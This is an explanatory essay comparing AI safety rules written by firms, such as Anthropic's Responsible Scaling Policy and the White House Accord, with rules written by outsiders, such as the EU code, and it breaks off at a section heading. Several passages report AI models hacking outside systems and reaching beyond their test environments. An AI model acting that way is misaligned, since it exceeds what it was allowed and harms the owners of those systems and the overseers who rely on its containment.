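# Who writes the rules for AI: norms drafted by outsiders compared with norms drafted by the regulated firms

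## Who writes AI rules, and how the results can be compared

Companies that develop artificial intelligence work under many kinds of written rules. Some are laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024. Others are company policies, codes of practice, technical standards and statements of principle. The companies themselves write some of these rules, and academics, campaign groups, standards committees and governments write others. A "norm" is any written rule, standard, code or commitment meant to guide conduct, whether or not a court can enforce it. People disagree about how much it matters who writes a norm. Firms know the technology best and also have the most to lose from strict rules, and both facts affect what they write.

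Two texts show how far a firm's rules can differ from outsiders' rules on when someone outside the company must examine a powerful AI model for dangers. The first is version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put into effect on July 8, 2026. It is a frontier safety framework, the usual name for a developer's published account of the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The second is the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU code), which independent experts drafted and firms sign voluntarily.

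*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires firms that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test a model as part of the risk assessment before release. The firm must give the evaluators adequate access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A firm is exempt if it can show that the model is no more dangerous than a comparable one that already counts as safe, or that it looked early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must treat the missing tests as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

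Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Outsiders must review a report if it covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its officers, board or trust decide whether the public version leaves out that much. The trust, a body Anthropic set up to help oversee the company, can also ask for a review itself. Reviewers may not hold a financial interest in Anthropic or have a close personal relationship with anyone there.

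Under the EU code, a firm needs a reason to skip outside tests, while Anthropic's own policy requires a review only once Anthropic has found that the conditions it set are met. Two texts are too few to show that outsiders write stricter rules, and these two are not fully separate. The EU code lets a firm go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable, but the firm writes the criteria for "acceptable". Anthropic has also signed the code, so both texts apply to it.

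### The five roles

People tend to call Anthropic's policy "self-regulation", a word that covers several different jobs: drafting the text, approving it so that it has standing, signing it or otherwise coming under it, checking whether firms comply, and penalising breaches. One party can do all five jobs, or a different party can do each. In *International regulation without international government*, Abbott and Snidal (2010) met the same difficulty with labour and environmental schemes, whose activities range from negotiating standards to enforcing them. They sorted the schemes by whether one, two or all three of states, firms and non-governmental groups dominate.

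Anthropic handles nearly every part of its Responsible Scaling Policy internally. The employee who led the drafting of version 3.0 takes public responsibility for the changes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the check doesn't cover the quality of the results. The policy gives no outside body the power to punish a breach.

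The EU code separates drafting, approval and enforcement. The European Commission appointed the experts who led the drafting. They spent nine months on the safety chapter and took comments from firms, civil society and other experts, according to their statement accompanying the online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter* published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, then confirmed that the code was adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing is voluntary, but firms that sign must give the Commission's AI Office their unredacted safety frameworks. The Commission enforces the AI Act rather than the code. Following the code is one way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, though the drafters state that it is not conclusive evidence.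 The Commission's enforcement powers start on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties themselves, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003), since replaced by a later agreement, defined self-regulation as firms, unions, non-governmental organisations or associations adopting common guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves". It defined co-regulation as a law setting objectives and entrusting recognised parties in the field with reaching them. Self-regulation now usually means that the firms whose conduct the norms should constrain both write the norms and oversee compliance. Co-regulation means that private parties draft the norms and a public authority approves, backs or enforces them. The EU code is co-regulation in this sense,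 although the firms did not draft it. The 2003 agreement ruled out both methods where fundamental rights were at stake, but the risks the EU code covers include risks to those rights.

The term "soft law" describes a rule's legal force, not who wrote it. Marchant's *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* defines it as instruments that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. It includes private standards, professional guidelines, codes of conduct and certification schemes, as well as much of what governments write. The UK government, for example, wrote a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI and intends it to inform a global standard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, as soft law and counts 47 adherents to them. The only binding international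 instrument it lists is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which gives the states that join some choice over how it applies to private firms.

An organization can also draft rules without holding any of the other roles. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) in the voice of an imaginary developer, and the document binds no one. The comparison below shows who holds each role for eight AI instruments.

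| Instrument | Drafts | Approves | Signs or comes under it | Checks | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic staff | Anthropic's board, after consulting its trust | Anthropic | Anthropic, with a yearly outside check of procedure | Anthropic |
| Google's AI principles | Google | Google | Google's employees | Google | Google |
| METR's example framework | METR | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
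| OECD AI principles | OECD | Member governments | 47 adherents | OECD policy observatory follows what governments do | Nobody |
| UK code on AI cyber security | UK government | UK government | Any organisation that chooses to | The organisation itself | Nobody |
| EU code, safety chapter | Independent experts | Commission and AI Board | Firms that choose to | The firm, outside evaluators and the AI Office | Commission, through the AI Act |
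| Council of Europe convention on AI | Negotiating states | Ratifying states | Ratifying states | The states that have joined | National authorities, through domestic law |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Commission | European Parliament and Council | Every provider on the EU market | AI Office | Commission |

Three of the eight have a public enforcer, and independent experts drafted one of those three.

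### Outsiders and insiders

Strictly, an outsider is an author whom the norm will not bind. This test settles the clear cases but leaves many people in between. An academic may run a laboratory on company grants. A former employee has knowledge that other outsiders lack, but may also have friends at the firm and own shares in it. Employees who petition their firm for tighter limits are insiders by contract but side with its critics on that question. It makes more sense to place authors on a scale, based on who pays them and what they would lose by annoying the industry.

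The drafters of the EU code's safety chapter called themselves independent and also mentioned their experience in industry. They urged the AI Office to recruit as the UK's AI Security Institute does, which they said has hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In its rule for choosing reviewers, Anthropic warns against any team that relies "entirely" on continued work with AI developers for its income and standing, which still allows considerable dependence. Rules written by outsiders can also include ideas from the firms. METR based its example framework mainly on the EU code, and secondarily on a Californian law and the common elements of policies that AI companies had already published.

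### How much AI soft law there is, and who wrote it

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University made the broadest count of AI soft law by type of author. They report in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that their 2021 database holds 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 to 2019. Earlier lists were much shorter. *Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites three, with 36, 80 and just over 150 documents.

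Industry wrote fewer of the soft law programmes than the term "soft law" might suggest. Public bodies acting alone created 36% of them, alliances of government, firms and non-profits 21%, and alliances of firms and non-profits 12%. The shares vary widely by region, as the breakdown in *Soft law 2.0* shows. In the United States, firms acting alone led 23% of programmes, about the same share as government. In Europe, firms alone led 1.4% and governments 51%. Among international programmes, firms alone led under 1% and three-way alliances led half. These figures show who led each programme but not whose draft an alliance started from, which is often where a firm's influence would lie.

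About 30% of the programmes publicly mention any means of enforcement or implementation. That figure includes programmes that mention only staff training, an internal committee or a senior "champion", as well as those with third-party verification. The share with a real outside check is therefore at most 30% and probably much lower. Recommendations, strategies and statements of principle, which are hard to enforce, made up 79% of the total. There were also 60 standards and 16 certification or voluntary programmes.

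The count is now out of date, because it stops before the AI Act and before the first frontier safety framework, which Anthropic published in September 2023. Two later datasets don't update the split by author. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts instruments by legal force, from hard law down to non-binding papers. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) covers 13 documents from supranational bodies, of which only the AI Act is a regulation. Some of the older soft law has since become binding, as Pasqua discusses in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*. For example, the AI Act uses the definition of an AI system from the OECD, which has no power to enforce its own rules.

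### Four measures

To compare authors, one needs things that an observer could actually record. Four will do.

Legitimacy is acceptance that an author has the right to set the norm. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished legitimacy based on who takes part (input) from legitimacy based on results (output), and Vivien Schmidt later added the quality of the process in between (throughput). Researchers can check who sat in the drafting group, whether drafts and answers to comments were published, and what the norm achieved. They can use surveys to find out whether the people affected accept the author, since acceptance may not follow from any of these.

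Uptake is the share of the firms concerned that formally adopt a norm, and the difficulty is deciding which firms are concerned. The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole EU code, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The drafters of that chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the duties it deals with, so it places no duties on a number of the signatories. Among the developers of the largest models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed and Meta has not. Compliance is whether firms then do what the norm says, and measuring it takes evidence from inside the firm. The EU code has signatories assess their own adherence at least once a year and note any departures from their framework.

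Stringency is how much a norm requires beyond what firms would do anyway. It has four parts: scope, precision, checking and penalty. On scope, the EU code names four risks that every signatory with a model in this class must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but has no separate threshold for cyber-attacks or manipulation. Precision can vary within one text. A signatory of the EU code has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. Compliance with these deadlines is easy to check. The code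 also calls for "appropriate" safety measures, which it defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, and two honest auditors could disagree about whether a measure meets that definition.

Checking and penalties are easier to grade. The grade for checking depends on whether the firm, a party it pays or a public authority looks for breaches, and the grade for penalties depends on what happens to a firm found in breach.

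Adaptability is how quickly a norm can change when the technology or the evidence does, and in which direction it changes. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The drafters of the EU code's safety chapter suggested a regular review, every two years for example, with emergency updates in rare cases. The company is clearly faster, but the number of versions doesn't show whether its policy became stricter or looser. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened the policy by dropping its earlier commitment to bring its own models' risks down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Two months later it tightened the policy by giving its trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log.

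### What spoils a simple comparison

A difference between firms that signed the EU code and firms that did not may not be an effect of the code, because firms choose which norms to join. If signatories tested their models more carefully, the code might be the cause, or careful firms might be more likely to sign. Firms can also choose by chapter, as xAI did; it must now show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares eight large developers and finds no published safety framework at three of them, none of which is on the Commission's list of signatories. Comparing signatories with the rest would therefore partly compare firms that already had written safety rules with firms that had none. Records of the same firm before and after it signed are better evidence, where they exist.

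Observers can also credit a rule's author for compliance that results from the threat of law. Video game publishers created their rating system to keep government from interfering in their business, and *Soft law 2.0* uses this example to explain why firms accept soft law. If the ratings work well, that may show only that publishers believed the threat, not that they are good at writing rules for themselves. Similarly, signatories of the EU code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than firms that prove compliance in some other way, so their adherence is partly due to the AI Act, whoever drafted the code. The UK government announced plans for binding requirements on the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, to build on the voluntary commitments that firms had made at the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits. A firm that kept those commitments afterwards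 may have done so because it expected legislation. Separating the effect of authorship from the effect of the law would require studying the same text in a place where no law is expected, or texts by different authors under the same law.

The last problem is that the groups that write strict rules may also be the ones that check compliance. If a campaign group and a trade association adopt identical codes, but the campaign group sends inspectors while the association collects a form each year, the inspectors will find more breaches. The campaigners' code will then look less well obeyed even if every firm behaves the same. Over time the inspections may improve behaviour, and the campaigners' drafting will get credit for what the inspections achieved. This matters for AI because much of the evidence comes from the firms. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis from a research centre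 on AI governance, welcomes the company's new reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the practice of eight companies with the same passage of the EU code. Because one outside group makes all the comparisons, differences between the companies on that measure do not come from differences between inspectors.

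## The case for letting AI firms write the rules

People who want AI firms to write the rules start from the fact that outsiders depend on the firms for most of what they know about AI systems. A developer can see how a model behaved during training and which safeguards failed, while an outsider usually sees only the finished product and whatever the developer publishes. President Donald Trump made a version of this argument on September 29, 2026, after six AI companies signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House. He told reporters that the models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to get into them, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

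Khan (2026) makes a more careful version of the information argument in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a review of a plan for federal law that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published in June 2026. Evaluating a frontier model (one of the most capable) requires access to the model, up-to-date methods and people with the developers' skills. Khan thinks the US government has none of these now but could acquire all of them and then evaluate models on its own. The information argument is therefore a good reason to rely on firms now, but a weaker one once a government has its own evaluators.

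Supporters also argue that firms write more workable rules, because a firm is unlikely to promise a test that its own engineers can't run. OpenAI's plan fits this claim poorly. Khan found that its most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods and institutions that don't exist yet, and the plan never defines "severe risk". But OpenAI was proposing duties for a whole industry and a federal agency, and firms may write more workable rules when they expect to carry them out alone.

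Speed is another part of the case. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in AI had helped make an earlier House report on the technology obsolete. The White House agreement went from a first conversation to signatures in about a week, partly because it fits on one page and leaves most of the detail for later.

Finally, supporters say that firms feel bound by rules they wrote, because the people who drafted a rule understand the reasons for it and would be embarrassed to break it. Laboratory experiments in which players choose their own rules lend this some support, although the players, unlike a company's board, don't answer to shareholders.

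### When firms should plan their own controls

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer made a narrower case in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They asked whether a regulator should intervene in a firm's planning, its actions or the harmful results of those actions. A regulator can prescribe the action, for example by making every factory fit the same filter. It can limit the result, for example by capping the pollution that leaves the chimney. Or it can require the firm to study its own hazards, choose controls, write them down and follow them. They call this duty to plan "management-based regulation".

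Prescribing one filter works if factories are much alike, and a cap works if the regulator can measure pollution cheaply. If firms differ widely and the regulator can't measure results well, neither method works, and Coglianese and Lazer recommend a duty to plan. Food safety is one of their examples. A fish cannery and a juice plant have different hazards, and inspectors can't test every tin and bottle. US regulators therefore require such firms to find the points in their own process where contamination could occur, and to set and monitor controls there.

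AI fits these conditions fairly well. One developer may run a model on its own servers, where it can block a dangerous user, while another lets anyone download the model and loses that option. Results are harder still to measure. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control over AI or AI's progress in improving itself. There are also no accident statistics for disasters that have never happened.

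Coglianese and Lazer were describing a legal duty, however. The state requires the plans, can inspect them and can punish firms that ignore them. Their argument supports letting firms choose their own controls, but not whether to have any. California already applies something like their method to AI through SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and sets penalties for those that don't.

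There is some evidence that requiring firms to plan changes what they do. Lori Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, used records from about 31,000 US manufacturing plants, covering a period in which 14 states began requiring plants to plan how to prevent pollution. Plants under those requirements cut their releases of toxic chemicals by more than other plants did. Bennear could measure this because plants had to report their releases, in pounds, to a public register. No such register exists for the risks of frontier AI. Planning requirements are attractive because those risks are hard to measure, but for the same reason it is hard to learn whether the plans work.

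### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's version of such a plan. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows the usual steps clearly.

The company first sets capability thresholds, the capabilities at which ordinary precautions are no longer enough. OpenAI has them for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity and for AI that improves itself, with two levels. In OpenAI's summary, a model counts as "High" if it "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and as "Critical" if it could open up entirely new ones. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

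Staff then test whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI uses automated tests that it can repeat often, and slower work by experts where the test results look worrying. A low score is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to get its best performance.

A model that reaches High needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it. These can include training the model to refuse certain requests, watching accounts for misuse and protecting the model's files from theft. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too, because it could do harm before any customer uses it.

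The last step is the decision to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and the safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders then decide, and the board can reverse their decision.

The company's own staff define the danger, design the test, decide whether the safeguards are good enough and approve the release. OpenAI's June plan would add a yearly independent audit, but the auditor would check the firm against the firm's own framework. Khan objects that such an audit wouldn't reveal whether a public report was complete or whether the firm had cut too much from it. The proposed remedy is for firms to file an unredacted copy with a regulator.

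*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on September 28, 2026, over safety concerns. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report from the next day that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The information argument holds up well here, since people inside the company had seen the danger, but their knowledge protected the public only when executives acted on it.

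### The nuclear precedent

The strongest precedent for trusting an industry with its own rules comes from US nuclear power. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a relief valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A very similar fault had occurred 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but nobody had passed the lesson to the crew at Three Mile Island. Later that year, the utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes its history.

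INPO collected reports of faults from all the plants and circulated the lessons. It also wrote standards for how managers should supervise, how crews should operate and maintain the equipment, and how utilities should train those crews. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had concentrated on equipment design and paid much less attention to management.

Inspection teams spent about two weeks at a plant. They included INPO staff and engineers and managers on loan from other utilities, so some inspectors had run a control room themselves. The team reported in confidence to the utility's chief executive, and INPO graded the plant. INPO's president then showed how the plants compared at private meetings of the industry's chief executives. Rees found that a poor grade shown to a chief executive's peers was a powerful sanction.

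INPO's criticism was not always enough. For years INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, changed little. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's directors to deal with the management, and the top executives left in 1988. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer across the industry during the 1980s, but the NRC was also tightening its rules then, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

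In Rees's account, three conditions made the arrangement possible. The utilities depended on one another's safety, since another accident anywhere could have turned the public and the NRC against every plant in the country. There were only about fifty utilities, few enough for the chief executives to know one another. And INPO had the backing of the NRC, which could close a plant.

AI firms only partly share a fate. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had got into outside systems or reached beyond their test environments, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The White House responded with one agreement for the whole group, which suggests that politicians see them as one industry. Yet Rugaber and colleagues report that on the day of the signing Trump promised the government wouldn't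 limit AI development, so one firm's failure had not led to limits on its rivals. A class action over the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, targets OpenAI, whose models broke in. AI firms also compete much harder than the utilities did. Most utilities had captive customers in their own areas and lost nothing by helping a neighbour run its plant better, whereas an AI firm that shares what it has learned may lose customers to the firm it helped.

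The number of frontier AI firms is small enough for them to regulate themselves. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs in the United States, far fewer than the nuclear utilities. But every utility with a nuclear plant belonged to INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, and no agreement among American AI firms covers all of them, let alone the Chinese developers.

The US industry is furthest from meeting the condition that it have a regulator. According to Constantin's *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (2026), the administration was considering two models for an AI regulator in early September 2026, and industry would have run both. OpenAI's plan would require evaluation by a federal agency before release, but the agency couldn't block a model, and a developer could release one if the agency missed its deadline. Anthropic's plan, published eight days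 later, would let the government block or reverse a release, so not all developers want a weak regulator. In Europe, the Commission can already enforce the AI Act.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry organisation that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices US brokers. Like INPO, that authority has a federal regulator behind it. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and must approve its rules.

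### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 is the clearest recent example of rules that the regulated firms wrote. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI, and some reports call the agreement the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is part of SpaceX.

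Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, as Mascellino describes them:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
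- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text contains no penalty, but it leaves open that turning the measures into law may make sense later. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies already followed or had already promised some of the measures.

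Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the text, according to several unnamed sources. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported the story, and *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the sequence. Zuckerberg sat next to Speaker Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, and the idea came out of their conversation. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent round a draft before the White House lunch. Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. The story is probably right, because two news organisations found sources for it, but it doesn't show which passages came from Meta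 and which from officials.

The Accord had no deadlines for more than two months. On December 3 the administration's AI task force met the six companies, and the White House announced several. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

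Hiring an auditor is easy to verify, but it is only the first step in an audit. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the pledges remain voluntary. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

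Supporters see the Accord as a sensible first step. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that it is in many ways positive and a path towards self-regulation, though it leaves questions open. Zuckerberg called it a start that the whole industry could agree on. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much and pointed to the recent hacking incidents, Rugaber and colleagues report. Critics of the Accord also worry about regulatory capture, the steering of rules towards the interests of the industry they govern.

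The signatures provide a small test of the claim that firms accept rules they wrote. Meta has not signed the EU code, which independent experts drafted, but it did sign the Accord, which its chief executive drafted. This fits the claim, but the Accord also requires much less than the EU code and carries no legal consequences, and either difference could explain Meta's choice. Microsoft and Amazon had people at the lunch but did not sign the Accord. Microsoft did sign the Dumfries House Principles, a set of ten principles for responsible AI. They were drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, after King Charles III brought developers and others together in Scotland. Evidently, a firm can accept a text drafted by outsiders even after turning down one drafted by its peers.

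### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a far more technical rule. In an essay published on November 22, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare their models and set shared safety limits. To calculate it, the developer gives the model a passage it has never seen and records the probability *p* that the model assigned to each word fragment that actually came next. The "loss" is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

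The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. On the formula above, this is a perplexity of about 2.7, meaning the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss had fallen to about 0.76, a perplexity of roughly 2.1. A small change in loss can therefore go with a large change in what models can do.

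Under the proposal, developers would adopt "common limits" that combine loss with other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but notes that a limit based on it has an advantage over one based on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computers.

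Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious faults as the basis for a limit. It covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it to write code or solve scientific problems. A limit on loss would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 as equals because their losses are almost the same, at about 0.904, although they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses.

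Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. A developer could stay under the limit by doing less pretraining and making up the difference later. OpenAI has measured loss on its own private code since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic also uses its own, so a loss of 0.8 at one company isn't comparable to 0.8 at the other. A company could also appear further from a limit by choosing code that is harder to predict.

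The information argument is most persuasive here. OpenAI had tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, and outsiders could hardly have proposed a limit on figures they had never seen. It also took a rival with similar experience to show in detail where the limit would fail. Competition between insiders provided some of the scrutiny that people usually expect from outside critics.

Both sides' motives are harder to judge. Publishing the figures gave OpenAI's competitors a clearer view of its progress, which Mowshowitz accepts was a real sacrifice. Yet the limit would also restrain those competitors, and each company would measure itself on code that nobody else can read. Kaplan works for one of the competitors, which has its own reasons to resist a measure that OpenAI chose. Readers can check the reasoning about GPT-4o and o1 whatever the motive behind it, but they can't check either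 company's loss curves.

According to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's two essays on the subject provides for outside checks. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published the second on November 30. Kaplan's reply does provide for them, through evaluators who work inside the companies. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of AI research that AI performs. Outsiders with that access would know much of what the firm knows, so the firm could no longer cite their lack of knowledge as a reason to write the rules alone.

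## The case for academics and civil society writing the rules

People who want outsiders to write the rules for AI usually give two reasons. One is that nobody should set the limits on a practice from which they profit. A judge who owns shares in a company steps down from its case, because even an honest judge may misread the evidence when their own money is at stake. The other reason is that people who bear a risk should have a say in how large it may be. If a company releases a model that helps criminals attack hospitals, the harm falls on patients, who get none of the company's revenue.

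The two reasons for having outsiders write the rules, that they are disinterested and that they speak for the people affected, favour different authors. A professor with no stake in the industry may never meet anyone a model has harmed. An illustrators' union speaks for people who could lose their work to AI, so it has a strong interest in what the rules say. Advocates often call both "civil society", although they might write quite different rules about, say, training a model on other people's pictures.

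Both reasons hold even if firms know the technology best. A developer's engineers may be the best people to estimate the chance that a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, but they have no special standing to decide how large a chance the public should accept, which is a question about values. Under a frontier safety framework, the company both estimates the risk and decides how much is acceptable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the BBC in December 2026 that recent cyber-attacks show companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026).

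### How an industry captures its regulator

Advocates of outside authors argue that firms could still shape the rules if a government wrote them instead, because industries are good at steering governments. The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of this problem, argues that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

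Regulated firms can have a much stronger incentive than consumers to influence a rule. Suppose a rule would bring five firms $20 million each and cost 100 million consumers a dollar each. The firms will pay for lobbyists and campaign donations, but no consumer will spend an afternoon reading a bill to save a dollar. Politicians need money and votes, and they hear mainly from the firms. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. States tended to set higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, and where railway hauls were long enough that trucks posed little threat.

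In Stigler's account, firms want regulation because it keeps competitors out. In AI, an example would be a licence that only the largest developers could afford. But an industry can also use its influence to weaken or prevent rules. Critics can therefore allege capture whether an AI law is strict enough to hurt start-ups or lax enough to spare the largest developers, so the allegation isn't worth much without a test.

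Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a test for claims of capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone alleging capture should first say what the public interest required, in terms that an opponent could dispute. They should then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the change and did something that could plausibly have caused it. Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the rules still do some good.

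The White House Accord shows how hard it is to prove capture. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the text, which is certainly action by the industry. But a critic would also have to show that the administration would otherwise have obtained something better for the public, and nobody knows what it would have obtained.

Firms can also gain control over a rule-maker without favours or donations, by overwhelming it with technical material. Wendy Wagner called this "information capture" in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). A US agency that proposes a rule must consider the comments it receives, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignored an important one. A company that might sue later needs to have raised its objections at this stage. Its lawyers therefore submit every objection they can think of, in full technical detail, and face no penalty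 for excess. The agency's staff spend months answering. A campaign group with two employees can't read it all and drops out, leaving only the industry to argue with the agency.

In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters looked for this pattern in 90 US rules on toxic air pollution. Industry supplied about four-fifths of the comments. Before the agency published its proposals, industry also had roughly 170 times as many informal contacts with it as public interest groups did. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 US rules and almost 1,700 comments in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) and found that business commenters influenced the final text while others did not.

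Regulatory capture is likely in AI too. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make it more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulator, and resources concentrated in a few firms. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise ask experts for help, and the experts they find work for the dominant companies. But the paper uses this to warn against hasty regulation, so the theory of capture can support having fewer rules as easily as having different people write them.

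### What 17 experts saw in AI policy

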